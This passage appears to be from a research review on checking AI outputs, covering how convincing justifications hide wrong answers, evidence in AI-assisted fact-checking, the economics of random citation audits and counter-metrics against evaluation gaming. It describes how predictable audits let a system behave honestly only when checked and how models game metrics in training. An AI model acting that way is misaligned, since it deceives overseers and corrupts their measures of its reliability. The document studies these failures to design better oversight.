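v_{\text{FP}} &= \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G=0,\, c_0=0], & v_{\text{TN}} &= \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G=0,\, c_0=1],\\
v_{\text{FN}} &= \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G=1,\, c_0=0], & v_{\text{TP}} &= \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G=1,\, c_0=1].
\end{aligned}
$$

The final score is their average:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}}{4}.$$

The equal weights stop a rater from scoring well by trusting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. But that rater scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right answers, so $v_{\text{bal}}$ is 0.5.

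Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on 200 questions sampled from each of five benchmarks in maths and factual knowledge. The raters were three inexpensive language models. The table compares two of the tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.9% | 95.9% |
| Wrong answers that the rater first accepted ($v_{\text{FP}}$) | 59.5% | 7.3% |
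| Wrong answers that the rater first rejected ($v_{\text{TN}}$) | 76.4% | 26.3% |
| Right answers that the rater first rejected ($v_{\text{FN}}$) | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| Right answers that the rater first accepted ($v_{\text{TP}}$) | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Average ($v_{\text{bal}}$) | 80.4% | 56.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 made far fewer mistakes, but its justifications made them much harder to spot. Of the wrong answers that raters had rejected at first, they still rejected only 26.3% after seeing the justification.

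Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself. DeepSeek-V3 got only about 4% of the answers wrong, probably on harder questions than most of those Llama missed. Any errors in the benchmark's answer key would also make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models, Tülu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through post-training. They conclude that verifiability stayed flat or got worse as accuracy rose, but their full results are more mixed. Between the base and final versions, $v_{\text{bal}}$ rose by 5 to 13 points for both models on all four benchmarks they reported. Almost all of the rise came from right answers. In all eight comparisons, raters became less likely to keep rejecting wrong answers they had first rejected. For wrong answers they had first accepted, rejection became more likely in some comparisons and less likely in others. Post-training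 therefore made justifications more convincing, which helped when the answer was right.

Changing the style of a justification didn't reliably raise $v_{\text{bal}}$. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered it on GSM8K, by up to 8 points. Two methods that added information did better. The first compared an answer with several other answers to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed, which raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 2 to 8 points in maths. The second had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and inserted a note beside each doubtful one, which raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 3 to 9 points on factual questions.

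There is less evidence from people. Nineteen undergraduates judging whether maths answers were correct were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% of the time with one, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator could test citations the same way, by showing some readers an answer with its citations and others the answer alone. This would show whether citations help readers reject wrong answers or only make them accept more answers, both right and wrong.

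### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in which 208 participants were given eight claims to assess. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict, the system's stated certainty and two evidence documents that participants could open on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

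The last column below is the average of the share of correct verdicts that participants used and the share of wrong verdicts that they declined. Like $v_{\text{bal}}$, it would be 50% for someone who accepted everything.

| Explanation | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Average of good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 68.3% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 69.6% |
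| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 68.7% |

The groups were almost equally good at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones, and they did not differ statistically significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that rewording an explanation helps less than adding information.

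The layout probably mattered too. In earlier studies of AI answers that linked to outside pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Here the documents were on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Explanations seem to have replaced some checking, since 83% of the group without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with them.

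Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved decisions. Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. The researchers warn that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, especially in documents too long or complex to check easily.

### Random audits

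Checking a claim against independent evidence costs too much to do for every claim, but random audits can discourage fakes even if they cover only a small share. Suppose an undetected fake citation gains $g$ compared with honest work, and a detected one costs $P$. If auditors check a fraction $a$ of citations and catch every fake they check, a fake earns on average

$$(1-a)\,g - aP.$$

This is negative when

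$$a > \frac{g}{g+P}.$$

If $g = 1$ and $P = 9$, faking stops paying once the audit rate exceeds 10%.

The assumption that auditors catch every fake they check is the weakest part of this calculation. If they catch only a fraction $d$, the audit rate has to exceed

$$\frac{g}{d\,(g+P)}.$$

With the same gain and penalty, the required rate is 20% if auditors catch half of the fakes and 50% if they catch a fifth. If they catch a tenth or fewer, even checking every citation won't make faking unprofitable.

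Detection depends on what the auditors check. Jeong checked 4,863 citations by biomedical AI agents and found that only 0.7% of the identifiers didn't lead to a real paper. A language-model judge found that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that didn't support the claim, and a different judge found 10.6%. Auditors who checked only that the papers exist would catch none of these unsupported citations, so $d$ would be zero for them. Auditors also have to look beyond the cited page to catch a false claim that a real page supports.

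The penalty also has to apply to each fake that auditors catch. Suppose a report contains 20 fakes, and the operator gains 1 for each fake the auditors miss but loses 9 once if they catch any. If they check 10% of claims, they miss 18 fakes on average and have an 88% chance of catching at least one. The operator then gains 18 and loses about 7.9 on average, a net gain of about 10 from faking.

The audits must also be unpredictable. If an operator can tell which answers the auditors will check, it can behave honestly only on those.

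In training, the developer can set both the gain and the penalty. The audit rate then affects which claims are worth making, much as the penalty does in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a claim earns 1 point unless an audit finds it false, in which case it loses 9. If 20% of claims are audited and the audits catch every false claim they check, a false claim loses 1 point on average, so making a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. Auditors who wrongly reject true claims would make the model leave out even more.

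An outside auditor has less control, because a company may gain a large contract and face only some bad publicity as a penalty. The 10% threshold is therefore useful only with realistic estimates of $g$, $P$ and $d$.

### Changing the test and adding counter-metrics

In *Design Sketches*, Forethought suggests changing the methods of evaluating AI systems from time to time, so that developers have less opportunity to optimise for any one method. It also suggests adding counter-metrics, which measure the harm that gaming would do, to a tool that rates public figures on the reliability of their past statements. Someone could improve their rating by saying only boring things or deleting old mistakes, so the tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes past statements. Forethought reports no test of either idea.

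The results from Amatya and colleagues are fairly good evidence for using counter-metrics. KnowRL's score looks like progress only if one ignores the number of correct answers, and FAITH's precision only if one ignores the number of claims. An operator that reports citation coverage could also publish the number of true, relevant claims per answer and the share of questions that the system declines. But a model can learn to game any counter-metric that becomes part of its training reward, so the operator should keep at least one out of training.

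Changing the method makes gaming harder, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time. When Amatya and colleagues used a version of the LongFact questions generated in 2026 instead of 2024, scores for the same model shifted by about 19 points. A small choice in the formula can also change the score. The same biographies from the original Llama model had an F1@K of 44.2% with K set at 5 and 33.1% with K set at 29.

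Suppose last year's chatbot scored 70% on an old test and this year's scores 60% on a new one. These scores aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. If last year's chatbot scores 51% on the new test, this year's is 9 points better on that test. Evaluators should run both chatbots on both tests, because a new method can also change the ranking, as it did when Amatya and colleagues switched from web search to Wikipedia.

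Evaluators also need to keep the rules fixed while comparing systems. When Jeong replaced open-ended scoring with a fixed checklist for each question, the correlation between language-model judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. Evaluators could therefore keep the method fixed during each round and change it only between rounds.

Secrecy creates another problem, since Forethought thinks people will trust reliability ratings only if outsiders can audit the method. An evaluator could keep each round's questions and scoring rules private until the systems have answered, then publish them with the results. Reusing a small set of questions each round would show trends, although developers would gradually learn to optimise for that set. If a system's score keeps rising on the reused questions but not on the new ones, the improvement is probably specific to the reused set.
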